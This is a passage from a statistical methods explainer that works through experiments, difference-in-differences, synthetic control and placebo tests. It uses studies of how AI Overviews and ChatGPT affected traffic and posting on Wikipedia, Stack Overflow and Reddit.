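The time at stake is small for each person. Without summaries, people made about eight more visits to websites over the two weeks. If we suppose, for illustration, that each visit takes one minute, the summaries saved them eight minutes. But reading the summaries also takes time. Pew found that the typical summary had 67 words, which takes about 15 seconds to read. Each person in the control group saw about 42 summaries, which would take about ten minutes to read in full. The net saving could be close to nothing, or it could be several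 times larger if a summary also spares people from comparing the links. The researchers planned to measure time spent on the results page as a main outcome, but the April draft does not report it.

The unchanged ratings are good evidence against a large benefit that users notice, but weak evidence against a saving of a few seconds per search, which would add up over billions of searches. Ratings also don't measure whether people got correct answers. A reader who accepts a wrong summary may be just as satisfied as one who clicks through and finds the right answer, so summaries could make users worse off without lowering the ratings.

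### Randomising groups, periods or invitations

Agarwal and Sen randomised individuals, which works well when what one person sees does not affect anyone else's outcome. If it does, researchers need to randomise whole groups, such as schools, towns or topics, in a *cluster* design. Google could, for example, hide summaries on a random half of all topics, for every user, for a year. Publishers who write about those topics would then work almost as if summaries did not exist, and researchers could count how much they publish.

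Randomising clusters of people makes the estimate less precise, because people in the same cluster tend to resemble each other and each one adds less new information. For clusters of *m* people whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The variance grows in the same way when one person makes many searches. Agarwal and Sen's 770 users in the first two groups made about 91 searches each. If clicks on two searches by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the factor would be 5.5, and the 70,132 searches would carry as much information as about 12,750 independent ones. The researchers allowed for this by calculating their standard errors by person.

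Researchers also have to be able to identify the unit reliably. The Washington Post tested AI answers in its site's search in autumn 2024, assigning 37,561 readers to groups by cookie, a small file that identifies a browser (*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026)). A reader who used both a phone and a laptop could have ended up in both groups, which would tend to shrink the measured difference between them.

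A *switchback* design suits a market that cannot be split into separate groups. The poster site from the previous section could show AI-made posters to everyone in randomly chosen weeks and to no one in the other weeks. All buyers and designers would face the same conditions at the same time, so the comparison would include designers' price changes within a week. The design fails if effects carry over from one period to the next, for example because designers who quit during a week with AI-made posters will not return the next week.

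Agarwal and Sen did something similar with individuals by swapping their two main groups after the first two weeks. Search Engine Journal reports that people clicked more after losing their summaries and less after getting them back. This suggests the effect on clicks appears and disappears quickly, at least for the roughly 60 percent of people who had kept the extension.

Researchers use *encouragement* designs to study products that they can neither force on people nor keep from them, such as a chatbot that anyone can open. They randomise an invitation, perhaps a free subscription, and compare everyone who got it with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the product. Suppose half of the invited people use the chatbot, 30 percent of the others do, and the invited people make two fewer visits a month to news sites on average. Only the extra 20 percent could have caused the difference,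 so the estimated effect on them is 2 divided by 0.2, or ten fewer visits a month each. Contractor and Reyes's larger estimate for students who actually used AI relies on the same kind of division. This method is valid only if the invitation affects visits solely through use of the chatbot and puts nobody off using it. The result applies to the people whom the invitation persuaded, and the effect on those who would have used the chatbot anyway may be quite different.

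## Before-and-after comparisons, worked through on Wikipedia traffic

Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 and began doing the same in the European Union in early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used such differences in timing between countries to estimate how the summaries affected traffic to Wikipedia, which publishes its traffic figures and has many of the same articles in several languages.

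The paper's earlier and current versions analyse the launch differently. The earlier version follows the daily page views of 52,262 English articles and of the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, from October 28, 2023 to August 14, 2024. Its "after" period starts on March 22, 2024, when Google began testing the summaries on Americans. The current version counts monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024, and compares about half a million English articles with their German or French counterparts. The estimated loss is about 15 percent in the earlier version and about 5 percent in the current one, and most of that gap comes from how they do the subtraction.

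### Subtracting one change from another

In the earlier data, the average English article had 1,458 views a day before March 22 and 1,216 after, a fall of 242. In the other four editions taken together, the average fell from about 153 to about 133. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

(1,216 − 1,458) − (133 − 153) = −222 views a day

The result is the effect of the summaries plus an error. The error is the change in traffic that English Wikipedia would have had without the summaries, minus the change in the other editions. The *parallel trends* assumption is that this error is zero. No data can confirm the assumption, because nobody observed English Wikipedia in the summer of 2024 without AI Overviews.

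The assumption also depends on the unit. Subtracting views assumes that without the summaries an English article would have lost the same *number* of views as its counterparts, about 20 a day. We could instead assume it would have lost the same *percentage*. English views fell to 0.834 of their earlier level and the others to 0.869. Dividing 0.834 by 0.869 gives 0.96, so under this assumption the summaries reduced English views by about 4 percent.

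| | English, before → after | Other editions, before → after | Effect, assuming equal losses in number | Effect, assuming equal losses in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily page views, against four editions | 1,458 → 1,216 | 153 → 133 | −222 (15%) | about −4% |
| Monthly search visits, against German | 4,222 → 3,559 | 624 → 557 | −595 (14%) | −5.45% |
| Monthly search visits, against French | 4,305 → 3,625 | 578 → 511 | −614 (14%) | −4.82% |

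The current version's main estimates are 5.45 and 4.82 percent, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan translate into roughly 100 million lost visits a month. If they had subtracted numbers again, they would have reported about 14 percent from the new data as well.

Equal percentage changes are much easier to believe than equal changes in the number of views. Both assumptions can hold only if the groups start at the same level or neither would have changed, and the average English article started with more than nine times the views of its counterparts. Equal changes in views would mean that without AI Overviews, English Wikipedia would have lost 1.4 percent of its views between winter and summer while the other editions lost 13 percent. When students go on holiday and people spend more time outdoors, traffic falls by a share of the readership, so a bigger readership loses more views.

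### What the regression adds

Researchers rarely do this calculation on four averages. They fit a regression to every article on every day, in this case 46.5 million observations:

*Y*ᵢₗₜ = αᵢₗ + δₜ + β(Englishₗ × Afterₜ) + εᵢₗₜ

Here *Y*ᵢₗₜ is the number of views of article *i* in language *l* on day *t*. The term αᵢₗ is a *fixed effect*, a separate constant for each article in each language, which accounts for lasting differences such as an article always being more popular in English than in Hindi. The fixed effect δₜ is a separate constant for each day, which accounts for anything that raises or lowers views by the same amount in every edition. After accounting for both, β is the extra change in English after the launch. It is −221, or 15 percent of the earlier English average, almost the same as the −222 from the four averages.

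Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also report a version without fixed effects, which gives a decline of 16.6 percent, and they take its similarity to their main result of 15 percent as support. But that version doesn't account for the change in the other editions. Its 242 lost views are the fall in English traffic alone, and 242 divided by 1,458 is 16.6 percent. The two results are close because subtracting the other editions' change of 20 views from 242 makes little difference.

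The same problem affects the earlier version's estimates by topic, which show English articles on culture losing 19.6 percent and those on science and technology 7.4 percent. These estimates also omit fixed effects, and including them changes the figures to about 18.6 and 6.9 percent. The ranking is the same, but it still depends on the assumption that a popular English article and a little-read Indonesian one would have lost the same number of views.

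The percentage version uses a *Poisson* regression, a method designed for counts. It puts the right-hand side of the equation, without the error term, into an exponential, so that each term multiplies the expected number of views. β is then −0.035, a fall of 3.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 6 percent. When no observations are missing and all the exposed units start at once, this method gives exactly the ratio calculated above. Rounding 153 and 133 could explain the gap between 3.5 and 4 percent.

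Their last version takes the logarithm of each article's views and averages the changes, giving more weight to articles that were popular in English. The estimated fall is 8.1 percent, with an interval from about 6.6 to 9.6 percent. That interval does not overlap the Poisson one, although both come from the same data.

The average logarithm of views can fall even when total views don't. If one article falls from 100 views to 10 and another rises from 100 to 190, the total is unchanged, but the average logarithm falls by 0.83, which a researcher would read as a 56 percent drop. English articles that were briefly popular in the winter could therefore lower this estimate more than they lower total traffic. The estimate also weights each comparison language equally for a given article, whereas the languages with the most traffic dominate the Poisson model.

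Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's first reason for leading with numbers of views was this weakness of logarithms, which is worse when one group is much larger than the other. They considered the Poisson result conservative because they thought it gave less weight to the busiest articles. The four averages suggest a different explanation for the smaller result. Busy articles count fully in both calculations, and the result drops from 15 to about 4 percent once the expected loss is calculated as a share of English traffic. The current version of the paper uses the Poisson model throughout and cites the difference in scale between the editions.

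### How much the confidence interval leaves out

The estimate of −221 views has a standard error of 15, which gives an interval from about −250 to −191. The researchers *clustered* their standard errors by article and by date to allow for observations that move together. For example, a celebrity's death can raise views of one article in five languages for a week. Agarwal and Sen clustered theirs by person for the same reason.

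Clustering does not account for an event that shifts traffic to the whole English edition for months. The 2024 American election campaign probably brought extra readers to English articles that autumn, which would hide some of the loss in the current version. If English speakers took up chatbots faster than Germans did, the calculation would count the lost traffic as an effect of AI Overviews. For shocks like these, the earlier study's effective sample is closer to five than to millions, because it has one exposed edition and four others.

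The choice of articles can also create a false effect. The earlier version used articles that had appeared on a list of an edition's 1,000 most-viewed pages. An article may get onto such a list because of a passing event, and its views then fall whatever Google does. If more of the articles qualified through the English list, views of the English versions would fall further than views of the others.

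Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested whether the gap between English and the other editions was already changing before March 22. They estimate that it narrowed by 0.50 views a day, with a standard error of 0.27, and conclude that the trend is small and indistinguishable from zero. But the midpoints of their two periods are 146 days apart, so a drift of that size would account for 73 of the 221 lost views, or about 150 at the far end of the confidence interval. A second test, on the daily gaps between the editions, found a drift of similar size in the opposite direction, which was also consistent with no drift. The tests are too imprecise to rule out a drift large enough to matter.

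The researchers then used a method by the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth to test how quickly the drift could change after the launch without removing the effect. For modest departures from a steady drift, the weekly estimate stayed well below zero. This is useful evidence that the English edition lost more views than the others, but the estimate was in numbers of views, and the English edition would lose more views than a small one in any ordinary summer. Rerunning the analysis on a date before the launch, such as the spring of 2023, would be a more direct check.

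### A check from the experiment

The randomised experiment provides a second way to estimate the same quantity. In early 2026, summaries cut clicks from Google to websites by about 15 percent across all searches. About 90 percent of searches go through Google, and about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.9 and 0.4 gives an estimated loss of 5.4 percent of the edition's search visits, close to the 5.45 and 4.82 percent in the table.

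The agreement is partly luck. Google probably showed summaries on fewer searches in 2024 than in 2026, which would lower the product, but people often come to Wikipedia with the sort of factual question that triggers a summary, which would raise it. The experiment also measured clicks to all websites, and Wikipedia may lose more or fewer clicks than most sites.

An estimate of the loss across all page views has to multiply in the share that comes from search. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, put that share at 48 percent of human traffic in 2022 and 36 percent in 2025. Industry estimates cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan range from 70 to 80 percent, perhaps because they count only how a visit begins and not the further pages a reader opens. The lower shares imply a loss of 2 to 3 percent of page views, and the higher ones about 4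 percent.

A loss of 15 percent does not fit, because if the summaries affected only Americans, they would have had to cut their reading of Wikipedia by 38 percent. Even if 80 percent of their page views began on a search engine, that cut would equal more than half of the views Google sent. If 48 percent did, it would equal almost nine-tenths. The earlier version's Poisson estimate of 3.5 percent is well within the range of the product.

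Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes using search referrals as a measure. Referrals do miss some visits, such as those by readers who learn of an article from a summary and type its address later. But they record the channel that AI Overviews most directly change, whereas total page views combine it with links from other sites, links within Wikipedia and many other sources.

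### Launches on different dates

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan avoided one common difficulty by ending their data before the comparison readers got AI Overviews. Many studies instead cover a product that reaches countries one after another, and fit the same regression with a fixed effect for each country and each month. In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of every possible two-group comparison, including some in which countries that already have the product are the comparison group for countries that have just received it. Suppose summaries cut traffic by 2 points in their first month and by 2 more in each month after that. Country A gets them in May and country B in August. From May–July to August–September, B's average effect goes from 0 to −3, while A's goes from −4 to −9. Subtracting A's change from B's gives +2, so a product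 that harms both countries appears to help B. To avoid this problem, Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed, also in 2021, estimating a separate effect for each launch group in each month, comparing each group only with places that do not yet have the product or never get it, and then averaging those effects.

Researchers can also construct a comparison group with *synthetic control*, a method developed by the economist Alberto Abadie and his colleagues. They choose weights for the unexposed units, usually zero or more and adding up to one, so that the weighted average follows the exposed unit as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect is the gap that opens afterwards. For Wikipedia, a mix of 60 percent German, 30 percent French and 10 percent Japanese might best reproduce the English edition's path. No such average could match the English edition's size, so the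 researcher would first have to express each edition's traffic as a percentage of its starting level. With five months of earlier data, many different weights would fit about equally well. To judge whether the gap could be chance, researchers pretend that each comparison unit was the exposed one and see how often it shows a gap as large. With four comparison editions, even if English showed the largest of the five gaps, that would happen by chance one time in five.

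### What the count includes

All these methods start from a count of human readers, which is difficult to get. Around May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, noticed unusually heavy traffic that looked human. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that the foundation traced the traffic to bots built to evade detection, updated its filters and reclassified the visits from March to August. In the corrected figures, human page views were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024.

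The Foundation thought AI search and social platforms were likely reasons. The 8 percent compares one year with the next, so it includes the effects of both and of anything else that changed. It also covers all languages, while Pew Research Center finds that English has accounted for only about half of all views over the past decade. The figure therefore can't confirm or contradict an estimate of what AI Overviews did to one edition in 2024.

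Small errors in identifying bots can change the count of human page views by nearly as much as the effect being estimated. According to Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, bots account for 35 percent of page views. If filters count one in twenty bot views as human, the human count rises by about 2.7 percent, close to the 3.5 percent loss that the Poisson model found. An error that changes over time or differs between languages could distort the estimate, while a steady error would do little harm because it would appear both before and after the launch.

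Such a change seems to have happened on November 1, 2025. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025* records a jump in counted views in Latin-alphabet editions but none in editions that use other scripts. Anyone comparing English with Hindi or Japanese across that date would find a rise in English readership that may not exist. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's data end in 2024, before the jump, but an update of their study would be affected. Analysts at Pew Research Center (2026) dropped pages with under 5 percent or over 95 percent of their views from mobile devices, because that pattern suggests bots. They also dropped the article on Cleopatra, because Google's voice assistant had used it as an example query.

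The longer decline is also hard to attribute. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that visits from Google fell by 22 percent between 2022 and 2025, and that this accounts for nearly all of Wikipedia's loss of human traffic. But the drop doesn't establish why those readers stopped coming. Visits from Google also fall when people ask ChatGPT or watch a video instead of searching, and AI Overviews did not exist for most of the first half of that period.

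A contributor to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, cites a 23 percent fall in visits over the same years. The contributor doubts that AI summaries explain it and blames a generation that scrolls through short fragments and seldom searches. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the decline structural in its draft plan for 2026–27. According to The Signpost, one of the plan's targets is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10 percent by the end of December. The Foundation could meet that target even if AI Overviews took away many readers, provided something else brought others in, or could miss it for reasons unrelated to AI.

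### Wikipedia after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 is an earlier event and harder to study, because the chatbot became available in much of the world at once. Researchers have looked for comparison groups in countries without access and in articles that ChatGPT could not easily replace.

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) tracked twelve language editions from January 2021 to January 2024. Six, including English, Arabic and Italian, had readers mostly in countries where ChatGPT was available, and six, including Russian, Farsi and Vietnamese, had readers mostly in countries where it was not. After allowing for seasons and a long-term trend, the paper found that page views rose after ChatGPT's launch in five of the six editions in each group, and generally rose more where ChatGPT was unavailable.

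King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) announced the study by stating that ChatGPT "has not decreased activity" on the site. The data cannot support that claim, because views could have risen more without ChatGPT. Views also rose less where ChatGPT was available, as we would expect if it had a harmful effect.

The evidence for such an effect is weak too. The reported estimates average a rise of 0.08 log points in the group with ChatGPT and 0.14 in the group without it, a difference of about 6 percent. But the estimates range from −0.09 to +0.17 in the first group and from −0.06 to +0.26 in the second. If each language counts as one observation, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so the 95 percent interval includes both a substantial loss and a small gain. Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that they could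 not adjust for elections and other national events, and that people in the countries without access could have used a VPN. Four of those countries gained official access in November 2023, before the data end. Neither group showed a consistent change in edits or the number of editors.

In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) compared 2,206 popular English Wikipedia articles created since January 2020. They asked GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, to write an encyclopedia entry for each title, and scored how closely the two texts matched in meaning. Articles scoring above the median were classed as "similar", meaning that a reader could get much the same information from the chatbot, and the rest served as the comparison group. If people are substituting ChatGPT for Wikipedia, the similar articles should lose more readers.

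In the first six months after an article's creation, monthly views of similar articles fell by about 29,000 relative to dissimilar ones after ChatGPT's launch (95 percent interval 15,500 to 42,500). This was mostly because dissimilar articles gained readers, while views of similar articles barely changed. Calling the difference a loss caused by ChatGPT assumes that similar articles would otherwise have had the same surge. That is doubtful for new and popular pages, because many are about current events and a few big stories can raise views in one group and not the other. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so articles on more recent news would tend to be in the dissimilar group.

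The result for editing matters more for Wikipedia's future, since the site recruits its editors from its readers. Lyu and colleagues found about 7 fewer edits a month on similar articles, with an interval from 14 fewer to slightly above zero. The difference disappeared for articles older than ten months. They call this result suggestive and say editors may respond more slowly than readers. Their data cover only the first year after ChatGPT's launch.

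## Testing the comparison group with Stack Overflow and Reddit

Programmers posted 109,120 new questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 969 in September 2026. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) takes both figures from the site's public database. Chatbots almost certainly caused much of the 99 percent fall, but the site was shrinking before ChatGPT existed. To estimate ChatGPT's share of the fall, researchers need a comparison group, and they have disagreed about which sites or communities to use.

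Annual questions on Stack Overflow peaked at 2.18 million in 2016, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), and fell to 1.76 million in 2019. They rose to 1.86 million in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and dropped to 1.34 million in 2022. From 2019 to 2022 the decline averaged about 9 percent a year. Many users blame moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. The decline sped up after 2022, with 789,000 questions in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025.

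The database leaves out questions that users or moderators have deleted, so the count for any month shrinks over time. The count for July 2026 was 1,442 when PPC Land reported it in August, but 1,175 by late October. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the true decline is probably steeper than the counts show. The counts also don't measure how many people still read the site. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's senior vice president of community argues that people who predict the site's death mistake "a change in how people access knowledge" for the loss of the knowledge itself.

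### Comparing Stack Overflow with other sites

In one of the first large studies, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) counted weekly posts (questions and answers together) on Stack Overflow and on four sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two of the four, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, serve programmers in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, belong to the same network as Stack Overflow and take university-level and research-level mathematics questions. ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time, and its free version scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high school mathematics exams.

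The researchers compared the 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release with the 25 weeks after it. Stack Overflow's posts fell by 15 percent (0.163 log points) relative to the other sites, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 24 percent. The loss grew as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by an average of 10 percent, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The team's earlier version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated an average fall in posts of 16 percent, using data from 2019 onwards and a separate straight-line trend for each site.

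Stack Overflow's earlier decline was too slow to fully explain these results. Its weekly posts fell from about 110,000 to 60,000 between 2016 and 2022, or roughly 0.1 log points a year. The midpoints of the two periods are about 0.7 years apart, so a steady drift would have had to shrink Stack Overflow by 0.23 log points a year relative to the other sites, or about 21 percent, to produce a fall of 0.163 log points. Even if the other sites had not been shrinking at all, the earlier trend would account for less than half of the average effect. It would account for much less of the 25 percent fall, because a decline of 0.1 log points a year removes only about 4 percent in five months.

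A shock that hit only one kind of site is harder to rule out. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is visible in the posting data, but the result held when the researchers dropped the Russian and Chinese sites and kept only the mathematics forums as the comparison. A slump in programming jobs, however, could lower activity on Stack Overflow and not on the mathematics forums. Some evidence from within Stack Overflow supports the ChatGPT explanation, since posting fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most public code to learn from.

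del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25 percent a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably took some posts from the comparison sites too. This is correct if all five sites would otherwise have changed alike. The researchers did not extend the comparison past May 2023, since chatbots had become better at mathematics and more models had become available in Russia and China. A comparison group can expire, and this one did. It can't tell us how much of the fall to 969 questions a month is due to AI.

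### Comparing the site with itself

Burtch, Lee and Chen used two other comparisons in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024). To measure the change in visits, they built a synthetic control from the 1,000 most popular websites. After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow received about a million (12 percent) fewer visitors a day than this control predicted. They also compared the number of questions on the site's 50 most popular topics in the winter of ChatGPT's release with the number in the same months a year earlier. Questions fell markedly, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the drop at about 20 percent within 15 weeks.

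Comparing with the previous year removes a steady trend. If a site loses 10 percent of its questions every year, the drop from autumn to winter is the same in both years and cancels out. If the decline had sped up for some other reason, the result would be wrong, but probably not by much, because the midpoints of the autumn and winter periods were only about 12 weeks apart. A decline that went from 10 to 20 percent a year would create a false effect of about 2 or 3 percent. A sudden shock that winter would be a bigger problem.

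Burtch and colleagues also ran the analysis on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities by subject, and found no fall in posts in the communities for the same programming topics. They think social ties kept people there. The result also counts against a general slump in programming as the cause of the fall on Stack Overflow, because a slump would presumably have reduced posts about Python on both sites.

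Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, estimate that questions on Stack Overflow fell by 14 percent on average and by 28 percent by May 2023. Their earlier conference paper, *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer* (2023), had put the average fall at 2.6 percent, about a fifth of the later estimate. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, report that the later version compares questions within Stack Overflow. Such comparisons tend to understate the loss, because ChatGPT could answer some questions on nearly every topic, including those in the comparison group.

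### Sixty-six false launch dates

Ibrahim and Zaki think that drift between communities could explain why the published estimates disagree, and they tested this on Reddit. Before calculating any results, they sorted its communities by what a satisfying reply would look like. The informational group has 26 communities, such as those for legal advice, personal finance and technical support, where the asker wants a fact, a procedure or a diagnosis. Another 29 offer support from other people, for example after a death or a break-up. Six serve casual curiosity, including one that explains things in simple terms. The comparison group is 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where people mostly post projects and photos.

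The researchers included only communities that were created in 2017 or earlier, had a median of at least 100 posts a month, and had no gaps in their records. They compared monthly posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with posts from December 2022 to May 2023. Using the same calendar months removes seasonal differences, and stopping in May avoids the protests of June 2023, when many communities restricted posting over Reddit's new charges for access to its data. They applied the regression from the Wikipedia study to the logarithm of each community's monthly posts.

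Posts in informational communities rose 5.1 percent (0.050 log points) relative to hobby communities. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.034 to +0.135 log points, so it includes zero but excludes any fall larger than 3.4 percent. An earlier study by Gao and Hahn of 17 Reddit advice communities found a fall of 8.3 percent.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 *placebo dates*, all before ChatGPT launched. For a false launch in December 2018, for example, they compared December 2017 through May 2018 with the same months a year later. ChatGPT can't have caused any change at these dates, so any that appears is drift or chance. The results below are in log points, relative to hobby communities.

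| Communities | At ChatGPT's launch | Average of 66 placebo dates | Range of placebo dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +0.050 | −0.004 | −0.133 to +0.093 |
| Support | −0.018 | +0.104 | −0.187 to +0.242 |
| Curiosity | −0.202 | −0.197 | −0.285 to −0.108 |

Posts in the curiosity communities fell by 18 percent after ChatGPT's launch, a result that chance would produce about twice in a thousand times if there were no real difference. But all 66 placebo estimates are negative too, and they average almost exactly the same loss. The curiosity communities had been losing about 18 percent of their posts a year, relative to the hobby communities, for at least five years. Without the placebo dates, a researcher would probably have reported the fall as substitution, especially since these are the communities where a chatbot seems most likely to replace people.

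This does not show that ChatGPT had no effect on them. Subtracting the average placebo estimate from the launch estimate leaves −0.005, and subtracting it from the ends of the confidence interval gives a range from −0.130 to +0.119. ChatGPT could have cut posts by 12 percent or raised them by nearly 13 percent, and the data would look much the same. The range would be wider if it allowed for uncertainty in the trend. The earlier decline might also have slowed by itself, in which case ChatGPT caused some of the decline after its launch.

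Ibrahim and Zaki write that every estimate matches its earlier trend, but this is less true of the support communities. They had usually gained on the hobby communities, by an average of 0.104 log points a year, but stopped gaining after ChatGPT's launch. The gap of 0.122 from the earlier trend would be a loss of about 11 percent, perhaps because people started to confide in a chatbot that does not judge them. However, the placebo estimates for this group vary so much that a gap of this size is not unusual.

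The researchers also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25, when far more people used chatbots. Posts in informational communities rose by 24 percent (0.218 log points) relative to hobby communities. The one placebo comparison of that length shows a rise almost half as large, at 0.092 log points. Google also signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and introduced AI Overviews that May, which may have changed how many people reached Reddit through search. The increase therefore can't be attributed to ChatGPT, although it makes a large hidden loss less likely.

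### Whether AI wrote the posts

The number of posts could stay steady even if people wrote fewer, because chatbots could be writing the rest. To test this, Ibrahim and Zaki used Fast-DetectGPT, a program that estimates how machine-like a text is. It runs a language model over the text and adds up the log-probability of each word given the words before it. It then subtracts the total expected if the model had chosen each word itself, and divides by the standard deviation of that total. AI-written text tends to score higher because language models pick probable words more consistently than people do.

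Detectors often mistake human writing for AI writing, especially when the author is not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore averaged the detector scores of 274,411 posts by community and period instead of labeling individual posts as human or AI. They then compared the change from 2021–22 to 2024–25 in informational communities with the change in hobby communities. Comparing changes cancels out any detector bias that stays the same over time.

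The average score fell by 0.102 in informational communities and by 0.155 in hobby communities, so informational communities rose by 0.053 relative to hobby communities. To turn this into a share of posts, the researchers had four AI models write posts to match the titles of real ones. Posts by GPT-4o scored 2.48 higher than human posts on average. If a fraction *f* of posts were AI-written, the community's average would rise by 2.48*f*, so *f* is 0.053 divided by 2.48, or about 2.1 percent. For GLM-5.2, the hardest model to detect, the difference was 1.56, which gives a share of 3.4 percent.

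AI-written posts could hide a fall as large as Gao and Hahn's 8.3 percent if AI had written at least 5.1 percent of informational posts beyond its share in hobby communities. Their fall is −0.086 log points, and the confidence interval for the number of posts reaches −0.034. With that 5.1 percent, the number of human posts would be another 0.052 log points lower, and the interval would just reach −0.086. All four estimates of the AI-written share are below 5.1 percent, but only the GPT-4o estimate has a confidence interval that stays below it, with an upper end of 4.1 percent. The upper end for GLM-5.2 is 6.5 percent.

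The detector could score only posts of at least 200 characters. When the researchers looked only at posts of at least 500 characters, the estimated share rose to between 3.5 and 5.6 percent. The test also covers a later period than the main result. AI-written posts were presumably rarer in the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, so they are less likely to have distorted the 5.1 percent estimate than the 24 percent one.

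The evidence on replies is weaker. Fast-DetectGPT could not reliably recognise short replies by most of the models, so the researchers added a second detector, Binoculars. With Binoculars, they found no relative increase in AI-written replies (a change of −0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −3.0 to +2.2). But neither detector could reliably recognise replies by GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3, a popular Chinese model, so the test could have missed an increase in replies written with those models.

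### What Reddit can tell us about Stack Overflow

The Reddit result does not overturn the Stack Overflow estimates, and Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that the two sites may differ. Stack Overflow has strict rules about what people can ask, so someone with a borderline question may prefer a chatbot. On Reddit people can ask for experience and opinions, and many want to hear from a person. The placebo dates show how Reddit's communities drifted apart before ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence of how Stack Overflow drifted from the mathematics forums. The drift on Reddit was also gradual, whereas Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. At the earlier rate, that fall would have taken several years.

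Ibrahim and Zaki also claim that no earlier study compared the affected communities, over the same months, with communities that AI could not easily replace. This is too strong, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did so with the mathematics forums. Ibrahim and Zaki describe those forums as "other websites", but they were a better comparison than that suggests, since they share Stack Overflow's software, voting system and owner. The real advantage of the Reddit study is that it has 90 comparison communities, so an odd event in one hardly affects the result, while two mathematics forums could easily share a shock unrelated to AI.

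Hobby communities are not perfectly protected from AI either. One of the 90 is for book recommendations, which a chatbot can supply. If ten of the 90 had lost a fifth of their posts to ChatGPT, the average for the hobby group would have fallen by about 0.025 log points, and the estimate for informational communities would be too high by that amount. Correcting for this would reduce the estimated rise from 5.1 percent to about 2.5 percent.

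### How much drift could hide a fall

The claim that posts did not fall by more than 3.4 percent assumes that informational and hobby communities would have changed alike without ChatGPT. The placebo estimates for informational communities support this because they average close to zero. But individual estimates are often not close to zero, and the largest positive one is +0.093. If posts in informational communities were rising by that much when ChatGPT arrived, the rise would hide part of any loss.

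A cautious calculation, which Ibrahim and Zaki do not make, subtracts such a drift from the lower end of the confidence interval:

−0.034 − 0.093 = −0.127

This is a fall of about 12 percent. Gao and Hahn's 8.3 percent is possible again, but the 14 percent that Xue and colleagues found on Stack Overflow is not. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of drift.

| Upward drift allowed (log points) | Lower end of the interval | Largest fall the data allow |
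|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.034 | 3% |
| 0.052 | −0.086 | 8% |
| 0.093, the largest upward placebo estimate | −0.127 | 12% |
| 0.133, the largest placebo estimate in either direction | −0.167 | 15% |
| 0.254 | −0.288 | 25% |

The calculation is cautious because it counts some chance variation twice, once in the spread of the placebo estimates and once in the confidence interval. At the five placebo dates in December, which overlap least, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.052, close to the usual standard error of 0.048, so the interval may be about right as it stands. But the drift after ChatGPT's launch could be larger than any before it. The gap between informational and hobby communities rose to +0.34 during the protests of summer 2023 and reached +0.36 in early 2024. The researchers left both episodes out of their main comparison, but placebo dates from quieter years would not have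 predicted either.

Adding the highest estimate of AI-written posts, 3.4 percent, to the largest upward drift would allow a fall of 15 percent. This figure uses the least favourable value at every step, including an AI share from 2024–25, when it was probably higher than in early 2023.

Rambachan and Roth's method, which the Wikipedia study used, makes this kind of calculation systematic. The researcher sets a limit on the drift after the launch and calculates every effect that fits both the data and the limit. There are two common ways to set the limit:

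- **By size.** The drift from one period to the next after the launch can be at most *M* times the largest such drift before it. If *M* is 1, the future can be as bad as the worst of the past. If *M* is 0, there is no drift and the ordinary confidence interval applies.
- **By smoothness.** The drift can continue along its earlier path, but its slope can change by no more than *M* from one period to the next. If *M* is 0, this subtracts a straight line, much as the calculation for the curiosity communities did.

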